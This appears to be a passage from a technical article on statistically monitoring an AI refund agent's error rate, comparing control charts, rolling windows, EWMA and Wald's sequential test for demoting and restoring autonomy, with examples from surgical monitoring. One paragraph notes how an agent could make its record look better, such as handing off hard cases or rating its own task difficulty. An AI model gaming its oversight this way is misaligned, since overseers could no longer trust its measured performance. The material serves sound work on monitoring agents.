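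A change is easiest to detect in the second stage, because a physician checks every case. If that stage covers 500 patients in the minimum eight weeks, it produces about 62 verdicts a week, so a method that needs 150 verdicts would take about two and a half weeks. Detection is much harder in the third stage. If the system wrote 500 prescriptions a month, the physician would review 50 and expect to find one error at a 2% error rate and three at 6%. A rule that flagged the system after three or more errors in a month would catch a degraded system in 58% of months and wrongly flag a healthy one in 8%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months, and the first two stages take at least 12 weeks, which leaves about nine months for the third. Over those nine months, the rule would have about an even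 chance of flagging a healthy system at least once. Reviewing every side effect and escalation protects patients further, but only the random sample should go into the monthly count.

More than 10,000 cases were also tested in advance, according to Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. If those cases resembled the live patients, an observed error rate of 2% would put the true rate between 1.7% and 2.3%, a far more precise estimate than any stage of the pilot could give. But live patients may take worse photographs or describe their history differently, and 100 of them are too few to detect a modest difference in the error rate.

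Another Utah pilot has larger stages. It uses a system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If no serious harm occurred in either stage, the limits on the rate of serious harm would be 1.2% and 0.3%. Results from the first five months generally matched physicians' judgment, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cautions that the sample was small.

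### The cost of a wrong baseline

An error in the baseline changes how often the monitor raises false alarms. Take a CUSUM chart, which adds up the log-likelihood ratio scores, never lets the total fall below zero and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold h. With h = 4 and scores built for a baseline of 2% and a degraded rate of 6%, a first-order approximation puts the ARL0 at about 2,600 refunds, or one false alarm every 26 days. If the healthy agent's true rate is 3%, the same approximation gives about 630 refunds, so false alarms come four times as often. (The approximation ignores how far the total jumps past the threshold, so the real figures are somewhat longer.)

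The difference comes from the downward drift that keeps a healthy agent's total below the threshold. This drift averages 0.019 per refund at a true error rate of 2% but only 0.007 at 3%, so a short run of chance errors is more likely to push the total over the threshold at 3%. The drift disappears at an error rate of about 3.65%.

A trial of 500 refunds with ten errors can't rule out a true rate almost that high. In the table below, the shop sees a 2% error rate in trials of different lengths and builds the same chart each time. The last column gives the ARL0 if the agent's true rate is at the top of the 95% range.

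| Errors / refunds in the trial | 95% range for the baseline rate | ARL0 at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 / 100 | 0.2% to 7.0% | 85 |
| 10 / 500 | 1.0% to 3.6% | 350 |
| 20 / 1,000 | 1.2% to 3.1% | 580 |
| 60 / 3,000 | 1.5% to 2.6% | 1,050 |
| 200 / 10,000 | 1.7% to 2.3% | 1,580 |

Even with a baseline estimated from a month of refunds, the ARL0 could be less than half the intended 2,600. Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, point out that most existing charts for this kind of data assume an exactly known baseline, and they propose one that doesn't. A shop that uses an ordinary chart can keep refining its estimate during the first weeks of autonomous mode and treat early alarms as a possible sign that the estimate was too low.

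A baseline taken from a trial also tends to be too low, because the shop grants autonomy only to agents that do well in the trial. Suppose the shop requires two errors or fewer in 100 refunds. An agent with a true error rate of 3% has a 42% chance of passing, and when it passes it will have made 1.4 errors on average. If the shop uses the successful trial as the baseline, it will record an average of 1.4% for such an agent, whose ordinary performance will then look like a decline. A shop can avoid this by using one set of tasks to decide on autonomy and another to estimate the baseline.

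A baseline that is too high makes the monitor slow to detect a decline in performance. If the agent's true normal error rate is 1% but the chart assumes 2%, the chart's running total still tends to fall when the error rate triples to 3%. An alarm then depends on a chance cluster of errors and takes about 630 refunds on average. With the correct baseline and the same threshold, it would take about 230.

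### Choosing the degraded rate

The shop can measure the baseline rate, but it has to choose the degraded rate. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) compares this choice to setting the smallest clinically important effect before a medical trial. The shop has to decide how many errors it would take before it preferred to have people approve every refund.

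Suppose approval costs $2 per refund, a wrong refund costs the shop $40 on average, and the approvers catch every error. Approval saves money once the agent's error rate passes 5%, so 6% is a reasonable degraded rate. If a wrong refund cost $100, the break-even point would be 2%, and the agent shouldn't have autonomous mode even at its normal error rate.

If the degraded rate were set just above the baseline, the shop would be watching for a change it could live with, and evidence of that change would accumulate very slowly. A monitor built for 6% also detects larger increases. If the error rate jumped to 10%, the total would climb almost three times as fast as at 6%.

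Smaller declines are harder to detect. The total rises on average only when the true rate is above 3.65%, so an agent that settles at 3.5% might go unnoticed for a long time. If the shop considers 3.5% intolerable, it should base the scores on a lower degraded rate. With 4% instead of 6%, the total rises on average when the true rate is above about 2.9%.

### When the work gets harder

A single baseline rate also assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same. Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of easy refunds wrong and 8% of hard ones, such as partial returns of discounted bundles. When a fifth of refunds are hard, its overall error rate is

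0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 8% = 2%.

After the holidays, the share of hard refunds rises to 73%. The overall error rate is then 0.27 × 0.5% + 0.73 × 8%, or about 6%. The agent has not changed, but its error stream looks exactly like the degraded agent's. The CUSUM total climbs by an average of 2.7 a day and will probably cross a threshold of 4 within a few days.

A shift toward easier tasks can hide a real decline in performance. If the agent's error rate doubled on both easy and hard refunds while the share of hard ones fell from 20% to about 7%, the overall rate would stay at 2%.

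The shop may still want to act when customers send harder requests, since wrong refunds cost it just as much whatever their cause. The useful response is to send the hard refunds to people and leave the easy ones with the agent. It would be a mistake to take away the agent's autonomy altogether or to search for a fault in it. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011), in *Monitoring binary outcomes using risk-adjusted charts*, give similar reasons for adjusting for the mix of patients in medicine, where a surgeon who takes on high-risk cases may otherwise be accused unfairly.

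### Adjusting each score for difficulty

Steiner and colleagues keep a single chart but give each patient a different pair of scores. Their method needs a preoperative estimate of p, the chance that the patient will die if the surgeon performs as usual. For the shop, p is the chance that a healthy agent gets this refund wrong.

The next step is to define what a decline means when every task has its own error rate. Multiplying the probabilities won't do, because tripling a 40% chance gives 120%. The method multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by a chosen factor R. Converting the new odds back to a probability gives the error rate of a degraded agent on the same task:

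Rp / (1 − p + Rp).

The log-likelihood ratio scores follow as before:

- an error: ln[R / (1 − p + Rp)]
- a correct refund: ln[1 / (1 − p + Rp)]

For the refund agent, R = 3.5 is about right. It raises the error rate on easy refunds from 0.5% to 1.7% and on hard ones from 8% to 23%, and with the usual mix this takes the overall rate from 2% to 6%. For an easy refund, 1 − p + Rp is 0.995 + 0.0175 = 1.0125. For a hard one it is 0.92 + 0.28 = 1.2. The scores are therefore:

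| Refund | Healthy error rate | Degraded error rate | Score for an error | Score for a correct refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5% | 1.7% | +1.24 | −0.012 |
| Hard | 8% | 23% | +1.07 | −0.182 |

An error on an easy refund raises the total slightly more than an error on a hard one, but a correct hard refund lowers it 15 times as much as a correct easy one. After the holidays, the healthy agent makes about six errors a day but also gets 67 hard refunds right. The adjusted total therefore tends to fall by about six a day, whereas the unadjusted total rose.

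The adjustment also shows that hard refunds are the most useful to check. Once the agent has degraded, a hard refund contributes on average about 12 times as much evidence as an easy one. A shop that can do only a few audits should choose most of them at random from the hard refunds, but still audit some easy ones in case the agent gets worse only on those.

### The surgeons' records

Steiner and colleagues tested the method on 6,994 heart operations at a British centre between 1992 and 1998. In all, 461 patients died within 30 days, or 6.6%. The researchers used the first two years, with 2,218 operations and 143 deaths, to estimate how risk depended on the Parsonnet score, a rating that combines age, diabetes, kidney function and other facts known before surgery. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for the odds of an event:

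ln[p / (1 − p)] = −3.68 + 0.077 × Parsonnet score.

(The 2000 article gives the slope as 0.77, but Gombay and colleagues give 0.077 for the same data, and only 0.077 agrees with the risks in the original article.) The estimated risk of death ranged from 2.5% for patients with a score of zero to 86% for those with the highest score, 71.

The chart tested for a doubling of the odds of death. For a patient with a Parsonnet score of zero, death added 0.67 to the total and survival subtracted 0.024. For a patient with a score of 50, whose risk of death was about 54%, death added only 0.26 and survival subtracted 0.43.

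Adjusting for patient risk changed two conclusions. Trainee surgeons lost only 2.5% of their patients, and by March 1995 an unadjusted chart had signalled that they were outperforming their colleagues. After adjustment, their results were only as good as expected, because they had the easier cases. Just before the end of 1994, an unadjusted chart also signalled a rise in deaths among one experienced surgeon's patients. The adjusted chart gave no such signal, because it allowed for those patients' higher risk.

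The researchers tested how much these results depended on the estimated risks by recalculating the scores from 1,000 random resamples of the first two years' data. For the trainees, the 5th and 95th percentile paths both stayed within the limits. For the experienced surgeon, the 95th percentile path briefly crossed the limit in mid-1995. The conclusions are therefore fairly robust, but this check can't reveal a risk factor that is missing from the model.

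With a threshold of 4.5, a surgeon performing as usual would trigger a false alarm after about 9,600 operations on average (the ARL0), or roughly nine years at this centre. Gombay and colleagues note that more than half of false alarms come earlier than the average. If the odds of death doubled, the chart would signal after 215 operations on average. A simpler chart that added up observed deaths minus expected deaths would take 485 for the same ARL0, so the choice of scores matters even when both charts adjust for risk.

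Some of the hospital's problems also apply to agents. When a trainee got into serious trouble during an operation, a senior surgeon took over and the case went on the senior surgeon's record. A refund agent's record would also look better than it should if the agent handed difficult conversations to staff halfway through and the shop graded only the final payments. The Parsonnet score leaves out lung disease and the technical difficulty of the arteries, although both affect risk, because surgeons judge them subjectively. A surgeon who rated every patient as difficult would appear to do better than predicted.

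For the same reason, the agent shouldn't rate the difficulty of its own tasks. The shop should use facts it knows before the agent starts, such as the number of items or the age of the order. Conversation length would be a bad measure of difficulty, since a degraded agent may need more messages to settle an easy refund. The monitor would then classify the refund as hard and give an error on it less weight.

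Dividing the baseline by difficulty also leaves less trial data for each level. In 3,000 refunds, a healthy agent makes about 12 errors on easy ones and 48 on hard ones. The 95% ranges for the error rate are about 0.3% to 0.9% on easy refunds and 6% to 10% on hard ones. A shop with a month of data can probably use two or three difficulty levels, but not ten.

### A fixed baseline or a moving one

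The shop can keep its baseline fixed or let it follow the agent's recent behaviour. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated a case where a fixed baseline works badly. Five agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, answered 50 questions from their own memories and learned by questioning one another. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time. Agents that never replaced an old answer fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten, no better than guessing, so agents had to keep learning to stay accurate.

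The researchers combined all the agents' answers at each step into a single number that changed when the group's behaviour changed. When they calculated the control limits once, from steps 100 to 300, the number later drifted below the lower limit and set off repeated false alarms. When they kept recalculating the limits from the latest 200 steps, the number stayed mostly within them.

The case for a moving baseline is weaker for an error stream. Helm and colleagues monitored whether the answers had changed, which also happens when an agent learns a new fact. An error stream records only whether each answer was right. If the refund agent learns a new returns policy and applies it correctly, its entries remain 0 and a fixed baseline causes no false alarm. If the checker still applies the old policy, it will mark correct refunds as errors, and the remedy is to update the checker.

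A moving baseline can hide a slow decline, because each small worsening becomes part of the normal behaviour to which later results are compared. Steiner and colleagues discuss an earlier scheme that continually updated its estimate of normal performance. They acknowledge that updating helps when the first estimate is poor, but say it makes the scheme's false-alarm behaviour very hard to calculate.

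For demotion decisions, a fixed baseline is the better default, re-estimated only after an event that someone can name and record, such as a new model version, a change in the returns policy, or a signal that the error rate has fallen. Steiner and colleagues watch for the last of these by running a chart for falling death rates alongside the one for rising rates, and they re-estimate the baseline when it signals. Otherwise, a surgeon who had improved could get much worse again before the chart for rising rates signaled.

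A new baseline rate doesn't justify a new degraded rate. Suppose a model update leaves the refund agent with a 4% error rate and the shop accepts this. The shop should still watch for 6%, rather than the 12% that the old threefold ratio would give, because the 6% was based on the cost of wrong refunds and the update hasn't changed that cost. The shop will have to accept a slower monitor, since each refund now provides only about a sixth as much information about the shift.

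## Control charts and rolling-window rules

Once the shop has a baseline rate and a degraded rate, it needs a rule for raising an alarm. The simplest rules only count errors. Many tools for running AI agents use these rules, but the rules' false-alarm rates can be far from what a user would expect from the settings.

### A daily limit

A p-chart is Shewhart's control chart applied to a proportion. Each day the shop plots the share of refunds that the agent got wrong, and it investigates if the point lies above a limit. By convention, the limit is three standard deviations above the baseline. For n checked refunds a day, that is

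p0 + 3 × √(p0(1 − p0)/n) = 0.02 + 3 × √(0.02 × 0.98/100) = 0.02 + 3 × 0.014 = 6.2%.

Six errors in 100 refunds is just below the limit, so the alarm goes off at seven. A healthy agent makes seven or more errors on 0.41% of days, which means a false alarm about once every 246 days. An agent with a 6% error rate does so on 39% of days, so detection takes about 2.5 days on average. By then it has made about 15 errors, ten more than a healthy agent would have. If the error rate rises only to 4%, detection takes 9.4 days on average.

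The shop can act as soon as the seventh error of the day appears, without waiting until closing time, and the false-alarm rate stays the same.

The three-sigma convention comes from the normal distribution, which would give a false alarm about once every 741 days. Small error counts are skewed upward, so the real false-alarm rate is three times as high. *Cumulative probability control charts for geometric and exponential process characteristics* (Chan, Lin and colleagues, 2002) lists this among the chart's failings when errors are rare, and adds that the lower limit is usually negative, so the chart can't show an improvement.

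Another failing they describe is that a slight change in sample size can completely change the rule. Suppose the shop audits only four refunds a day. The limit is then 0.92 errors, so a single error sets off the alarm, and a healthy agent triggers a false alarm every 13 days on average. With five audits a day, the limit is 1.04 errors, so it takes two errors to set off the alarm. False alarms then come every 260 days on average, but the chart takes a month to detect the shift to 6%.

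It is safer to ignore the convention and choose the limit from the binomial probabilities themselves. With 100 checked refunds a day, they give:

| Alarm at | Days between false alarms | Days to catch 6% | Days to catch 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 errors | 65 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| 7 errors | 246 | 2.5 | 9.4 |
| 8 errors | 1,073 | 4.0 | 21 |

The chart's main weakness is that it tests each day's errors separately. Six errors on Tuesday and six more on Wednesday are together strong evidence of degradation, but neither day crosses the limit.

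Factory engineers add rules about consecutive points for this reason. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, similarly demotes an AI system whose error rate exceeds a threshold for two review cycles in a row. If a cycle is one day and the threshold is 4%, the rule demotes the refund agent after two consecutive days with five or more errors. It demotes a healthy agent about once in 407 days. It catches a shift to 6% in 3.3 days and a shift to 4% in ten days. Compared with the seven-error limit, it gives fewer false alarms and is only a little slower.

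### Rolling windows

A rolling window covers the most recent tasks or minutes, and the monitor recalculates the error rate as results come in. LangChain, whose LangSmith product monitors agents, gives the example of an alert that triggers when more than 5% of runs in the past five minutes end in errors. The blog tianpan.co (2026) suggests withdrawing autonomy when the error rate exceeds 5% over an hour, and AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* scores each agent over its latest 50 actions.

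*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a system that grants autonomy separately for each skill and automatically demotes a skill when people have to correct too large a share of its outputs in a window. Weber and Taneja base the trigger on a rate so that ordinary noise won't move the agent back and forth between levels. Whether this works depends on how long the window is and what correction rate triggers demotion.

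Suppose the shop demotes the refund agent when its error rate over the last 50 refunds exceeds 4%, which is twice the baseline. Since 4% of 50 is two errors, a third error triggers demotion, and an agent still performing at the baseline rate makes three or more errors in 7.8% of such windows.

Each window shares 49 of its 50 refunds with the next, so windows over the limit usually come in long runs. This makes it hard to tell from the 7.8% how often the alarm will go off. A new run begins only if an error arrives, the refund leaving the window was correct, and the 49 in between contain exactly two errors. This happens about once every 280 refunds, and the average run lasts 22 refunds. If each window were a fresh sample, a check after every refund would give a false alarm about every 13 refunds.

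Starting from an empty window, a healthy agent first breaks the limit after about 340 refunds. The wait is longer than 280 refunds because the window has to fill and because spells often come in quick succession. The shop would therefore demote a healthy agent about every three and a half days. A degraded agent would break the limit after about 56 refunds.

The calculation is simple if the windows don't overlap. With a separate batch of 50 refunds each half-day, false alarms come every 1/0.078 batches, or about 640 refunds, and detection takes about 86 refunds. Weber and Taneja use non-overlapping windows to decide on promotions and allow rolling ones for monitoring. This is reasonable because a promotion can wait for the end of a batch.

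The scan statistic is the largest count in any of a series of overlapping windows. According to *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (2021), statisticians spent 50 years working out its distribution when nothing has changed, and fast algorithms now make that distribution practical to simulate. A team can simulate its own rule by generating a long series of random errors at the baseline rate, applying the rule, and counting the tasks between alarms.

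Nobody can judge what an alarm means without knowing how many observations pass, on average, between false alarms. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (Ross, Adams and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a detector that signals five changes in 500 observations. If it raises a false alarm every 100 observations on average, there may have been no change at all, but if it raises one every 5,000, the changes are probably real.

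### Windows measured in minutes

A window measured in time can contain very few tasks. If the refund agent works ten hours a day, it settles about ten refunds an hour. A single error then gives an hourly error rate of about 10%, so the 5% limit suggested by tianpan.co would trigger demotion at the first error. Datadog's *Add a minimum request threshold for error rate alerts* describes the same problem with one error in two requests, and recommends evaluating the rate only above a minimum number of requests.

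The same rule works well for a busy agent. At 1,000 refunds an hour, a healthy agent averages 20 errors, and the limit of 50 is almost seven standard deviations above that average. A degraded agent averages 60 errors and would exceed the limit in about nine hours out of ten.

A very long window is slow to detect a shift. In a 30-day window with 3,000 refunds, the baseline is 60 errors and the three-sigma limit is 83. A degraded agent makes about four extra errors a day, so the total takes about six days to cross the limit, more than twice as long as with the daily chart.

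A circuit breaker, which is software that stops sending requests to a failing service, looks similar but has a different purpose. By default, Resilience4j's *CircuitBreaker* cuts off a service when at least 50% of the last 100 calls have failed. This is a sensible way to detect that a payment system is down, but an agent with a 6% error rate would almost never trigger it.

The circuit breaker in Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), a draft specification for running agents reliably, keeps a count instead. The count rises by one with each failure and falls by one with each success, but never below zero, and the breaker isolates the agent when the count reaches five. At a 6% error rate, reaching five takes about 1.1 million tasks on average, or 31 years for the refund agent. One correct refund cancels one error in this count, whereas under the refund agent's likelihood ratios it takes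 about 26 correct refunds to cancel one error.

### Two errors close together

Suppose the shop demotes the agent if an error comes within k refunds of the previous one. This window rule is simple enough to work out exactly. *Phase I Distribution-Free Control Charts for Individual Observations Using Runs and Patterns* (2025) uses the fact that allowing at most one error in any five consecutive tasks is the same as requiring errors to be at least five tasks apart. The rule can therefore be analyzed using the gaps between errors instead of overlapping windows, and the gaps are independent if the errors are.

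The average wait has two parts:

1. The first error takes 1/p refunds on average, where p is the error rate.
2. After any error, the chance that the next one comes within k refunds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If it comes later, it becomes the start of a new gap. The average number of gaps until a short one is therefore 1/(1 − (1 − p)^k), and a gap averages 1/p refunds.

Adding the two parts gives

mean wait = (1/p) × (1 + 1/(1 − (1 − p)^k)).

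For k = 10, the chance of a short gap is 18% when the agent is healthy and 46% when it has degraded. The mean wait before demotion is 50 × (1 + 5.47), or about 323 refunds, for a healthy agent and 16.7 × (1 + 2.17), or about 53, for a degraded one. Demotion at the first error gave mean waits of 50 and 17. With the wait for a second error, false demotions happen less than one-sixth as often, but detection takes about three times as long.

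These figures are almost the same as those for the 4% limit over 50 refunds. The shop could replace that window with an instruction staff can follow without software, but it would still demote a healthy agent about twice a week.

Reducing k makes false alarms rarer but soon slows detection. If the shop demotes the agent only for two errors in a row (k = 1), demotion takes an average of 2,550 refunds when the agent is healthy and 294 when it is degraded. The daily limit of seven errors does better in both cases, at 24,600 and 254. Two errors are weak evidence, and even two in a row raise the probability of degradation from 1% to only about 8%.

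### Counting the tasks between errors

Suppose the shop also tracks refunds that the agent pays twice, which happens once in 2,000 refunds when the agent is working normally. A daily p-chart doesn't work here because its limit is 0.72 errors, so every double payment would set off the alarm.

Chan and colleagues describe a chart for such cases that plots the number of items between one defect and the next. To set the lower limit, the user chooses α, the chance that a healthy process produces a gap short enough to trigger the alarm. The limit is

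ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − p0).

Raising an alarm below this limit is the same as using the two-errors rule with k chosen from a probability, α. For double payments, α = 5% gives a limit of about 100 refunds. From a fresh start, a healthy agent would set off the alarm after about 43,000 refunds, or 430 days. If the rate of double payments quadrupled, the chart would take about 33 days to raise the alarm, and the agent would pay six or seven refunds twice in that time.

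The chart can also have an upper limit, so that an unusually long run without a defect signals an improvement. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a machine attaches gold wires to computer chips and one joint in 10,000 is defective. A defect within 13 joints of the last one signals deterioration, and a run of more than 66,073 joints without a defect signals improvement.

These limits make false alarms very rare, but they also make the chart slow to detect deterioration. If the defect rate rose tenfold, it would take about 77 defects on average to get the first gap of 13 or less. Chan and colleagues find that, near the baseline, the chart detects improvements more readily than deterioration. A shop that mainly fears deterioration should accept a larger α or count the tasks up to the third error instead of the next one, which makes the chart more sensitive to modest increases in the error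 rate.

Gaps vary so widely that they are awkward to plot, so Chan and colleagues instead plot the probability that a healthy process would produce a gap at least as short. For a gap of n, this is 1 − (1 − p0)^n. A refund error that comes ten refunds after the last one is plotted at 18%, and one that comes after 50 refunds at 64%. Since the scale runs from 0 to 100% for every type of error, staff can follow ordinary errors and double payments on the same chart.

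### An average that fades

In a rolling window, an error counts fully until it is 50 tasks old and then not at all. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) instead reduces its weight a little with each new task. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, credit the chart to a 1959 paper by S. W. Roberts. Ross and colleagues apply it to the error stream of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. Each new entry X in the stream updates the average Z by

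new Z = (1 − λ) × old Z + λ × X.

Z starts at the baseline rate. The smoothing constant λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the latest task. The alarm goes off when Z exceeds

p0 + L × √(p0(1 − p0) × λ/(2 − λ)),

where L is the number of standard deviations allowed. (The limit is slightly lower over the first tasks, before Z reaches its full variability.) *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a comparison of methods for monitoring classifiers, warns that a high λ makes the chart susceptible to noise and a low one can delay detection.

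A value of λ = 0.2 is a poor choice for the refund agent, although that comparison repeats it as a suggested value and Ross and colleagues found it suitable for a wide range of problems. With L = 3, the limit is 0.02 + 3 × 0.047 = 0.16, but a single error adds 0.2 to the average, so the first error triggers a demotion. With L = 5, two errors within five or six refunds trigger one.

A smaller constant works much better when errors are rare. With λ = 0.02, the average varies about as much as the error rate in a batch of 99 refunds. The three-sigma limit is therefore 6.2%, as on the daily p-chart, but the shop can check the average after every refund. If the average starts at the baseline, three errors spaced ten refunds apart push it over the limit. A healthy agent sets off this alarm after roughly 1,200 refunds and a degraded one after about 80. Detection is three times as fast as with the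 daily chart, but false alarms are about 20 times as frequent, even though both charts use a three-sigma limit.

For this reason, Ross and colleagues choose L from the desired ARL0 rather than by convention. They estimate the relation between the two by simulation and publish formulas for L at different baseline rates. At a 2% baseline, however, their formula gives L = 3.8 for an ARL0 of 400 and L = 1.3 for an ARL0 of 1,000. These values can't both be right, because rarer false alarms require a higher limit. A shop should therefore set L from its own simulation.

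### When a simple rule is enough

The rules can be compared directly if every wait is in refunds and starts from a clean record.

| Rule | Healthy agent: refunds to a false alarm | Degraded agent: refunds to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| First error | 50 | 17 |
| Second error within 10 refunds | 323 | 53 |
| More than 4% of the last 50 | 340 | 56 |
| More than 4% of a separate batch of 50 | 640 | 86 |
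| EWMA, λ = 0.02, L = 3 | about 1,200 | about 80 |
| Two errors in a row | 2,550 | 294 |
| Seven errors in a day | 24,600 | 254 |
| Five or more errors on two consecutive days | 40,700 | 329 |

If the shop mainly fears large failures, the daily chart is good enough. When the error rate jumps to 10%, the chart signals on the first day 88% of the time, and a more complex method could save only a few hours. The daily chart also suits a shop whose verdicts arrive in batches. If someone reviews Monday's refunds on Tuesday morning, a monitor that updates after every refund has little advantage.

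Simple limits are also easier to check and explain. A support manager can check a limit of seven errors a day by hand and explain it to the person whose workload doubles after a demotion, but would find it harder to defend an alarm triggered by a weighted average reaching 6.3%. Gap charts suit errors so rare that most days have none, and an EWMA is useful when staff want a current estimate of the error rate as well as an alarm.

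These rules are worst at detecting small, lasting shifts. The daily chart takes 9.4 days to detect a doubling of the error rate to 4%, and the agent makes about 38 errors in that time. Crowder, in *An introduction to the Bernoulli CUSUM*, describes the CUSUM chart for pass/fail data as the quickest at detecting small increases in the share of defective items. Some of Crowder's designs signal at two, three or four failures in a moving window, so they look much like the rules above to the people using them.

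## The sequential probability ratio test and its use for restoring autonomy

The shop uses a control chart to decide when to demote the refund agent. Suppose it has demoted the agent, engineers have fixed what they think was the cause, and a person now approves every refund. The shop then has to make a single decision about whether the agent is fit to work alone again. It can gather as much evidence as it needs, and it stops once it reaches either answer. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) for decisions of this kind. The test is well suited to approval mode because people are already checking every refund.

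### Deriving the two boundaries

The test weighs two hypotheses: the agent errs on 2% of refunds (healthy) or on 6% (still degraded). The shop starts a running total at zero and adds the log-likelihood ratio of each refund, +1.10 for an error and −0.042 for a correct refund. After each refund, it does one of three things:

- If the total has reached an upper boundary, it refuses to restore autonomy.
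- If the total has reached a lower boundary, it clears the agent for autonomous mode.
- Otherwise, it checks another refund.

The boundaries follow from two error probabilities that the shop chooses. Let α be the chance of refusing a healthy agent and β the chance of clearing a degraded one. Suppose the shop refuses once the likelihood ratio, before taking logarithms, reaches some number B. Every sequence of refunds that ends in a refusal is then at least B times as probable from a degraded agent as from a healthy one. Adding up the probabilities of all such sequences gives

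1 − β ≥ B × α,

since the test always ends eventually and a degraded agent that the shop doesn't clear must be refused. If the shop clears the agent once the ratio falls to A, the same reasoning gives

β ≤ A × (1 − α).

Wald treated both inequalities as equalities, so B = (1 − β)/α and A = β/(1 − α). With both error probabilities at 5%, B is 0.95/0.05 = 19 and A is 1/19. The boundaries for the running total are the natural logarithms of B and A, +2.94 and −2.94.

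An agent that makes no errors reaches the lower boundary after 2.94/0.0417 refunds, which rounds up to 71. Each error adds about 26 correct refunds to that requirement. Only the counts matter, so staff can run the whole test from a short table:

| Errors so far | Refuse if they all came within the first | Clear once the agent has done |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 71 refunds |
| 1 | – | 99 |
| 2 | – | 126 |
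| 3 | 11 refunds | 153 |
| 4 | 38 | 181 |
| 5 | 66 | 208 |

The 5% figures are approximate because the total rarely lands exactly on a boundary, as *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) explains. An error can push the refund agent's total as much as 1.10 past the upper boundary, but a correct refund can push it only 0.042 past the lower one. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT course notes, gives inequalities that use these overshoots to bound the true error probabilities. The chance of clearing a degraded agent is between 4.8% and 5.2%, and the chance of refusing a healthy one is between 1.7% and 5%, probably near 3.5%. The shop therefore refuses fewer healthy agents than it planned, but the test is somewhat longer.

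### How long the test takes

The average length comes from Wald's identity: the average total at the end of the test equals the average number of tasks multiplied by the average score per task. A healthy agent finishes at about −2.94 in 95% of tests and +2.94 in 5%, an average of −2.65. Its score averages −0.0189 per refund, so the test takes

−2.65 / −0.0189 ≈ 140 refunds.

For a degraded agent, the same calculation gives 2.65/0.0267, or about 99. Allowing for the jumps past the boundaries raises these averages to roughly 145 and 113, which is still only a day or so of work.

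A fixed-size test with the same 5% limits would need 259 refunds, and the agent would pass with nine errors or fewer. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any other test whose two error probabilities are no larger than those of Wald's test needs at least as many observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The MIT notes call this result unexpectedly strong, because one might have hoped that accepting a longer test for degraded agents would allow a shorter one for healthy agents.

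The proof, as *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) describes it, assigns a penalty to each observation and each wrong verdict. For suitable penalties, Wald's test has the lowest expected total penalty. Another test that made no more errors and needed fewer observations would have a lower expected total penalty, contradicting this.

The theorem assumes that tasks are independent and that the agent's true error rate is exactly one of the two rates. If the refund agent's rate is 3.65%, its total tends neither to rise nor to fall. The test then takes about 190 refunds by Wald's approximation, and the shop clears the agent roughly half the time. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, the test can take longer than a fixed-size test at such in-between rates. That doesn't happen in the refund example, but a shop that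 needs an answer by a certain date should allow for a test that runs longer than average.

The error limits hold more widely than the optimality does. *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability* (2026) proves that such a test ends whatever the true error rate is, and that its error limits hold for every rate outside the gap between the two hypotheses. An agent with a 10% error rate is therefore even less likely to pass than one with a 6% rate.

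The limit on clearing degraded agents also holds when the shop estimates the baseline poorly, because it depends on the unacceptable rate of 6%, which the shop chose from its costs. If the true baseline is 3%, the shop will refuse more healthy agents and the test will take longer, but an agent at 6% will still pass only about 5% of the time. The limit is no longer guaranteed if the shop estimates the unacceptable rate from data. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which studies when an agent can safely replace step-by-step reasoning with a stored routine, proves that a test built on estimated rates can exceed its stated error limit.

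Researchers have begun to use Wald's test on AI agents, mostly before release. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies it to agents whose prompts, tools or models have changed. One example tests for a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80%, with a 5% chance of failing a sound agent and a 10% chance of passing a worse one. The paper says this takes an average of 52 trials for a sound agent and 34 for a worse one, but its formulas give about 54 for both. That is still about half as many trials as an adequate fixed-length test needs.

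*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that the sequential test needs about 58 sessions to distinguish 95% reliability from 85%, against 184 for a fixed sample. This overstates the saving, because the 184 figure comes from a conservative formula for estimating reliability to within ten points. A fixed-size test of the same two hypotheses would need roughly 90 sessions. The paper adds that a team must fix its stopping rule in advance, so the shop may check the total after every refund but stop only when the total reaches a boundary.

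### Published rules ask for much less

Most published rules for promoting an agent set a percentage and a minimum number of tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a power analysis before any promotion, which means calculating how often a rule would promote an agent that should fail.

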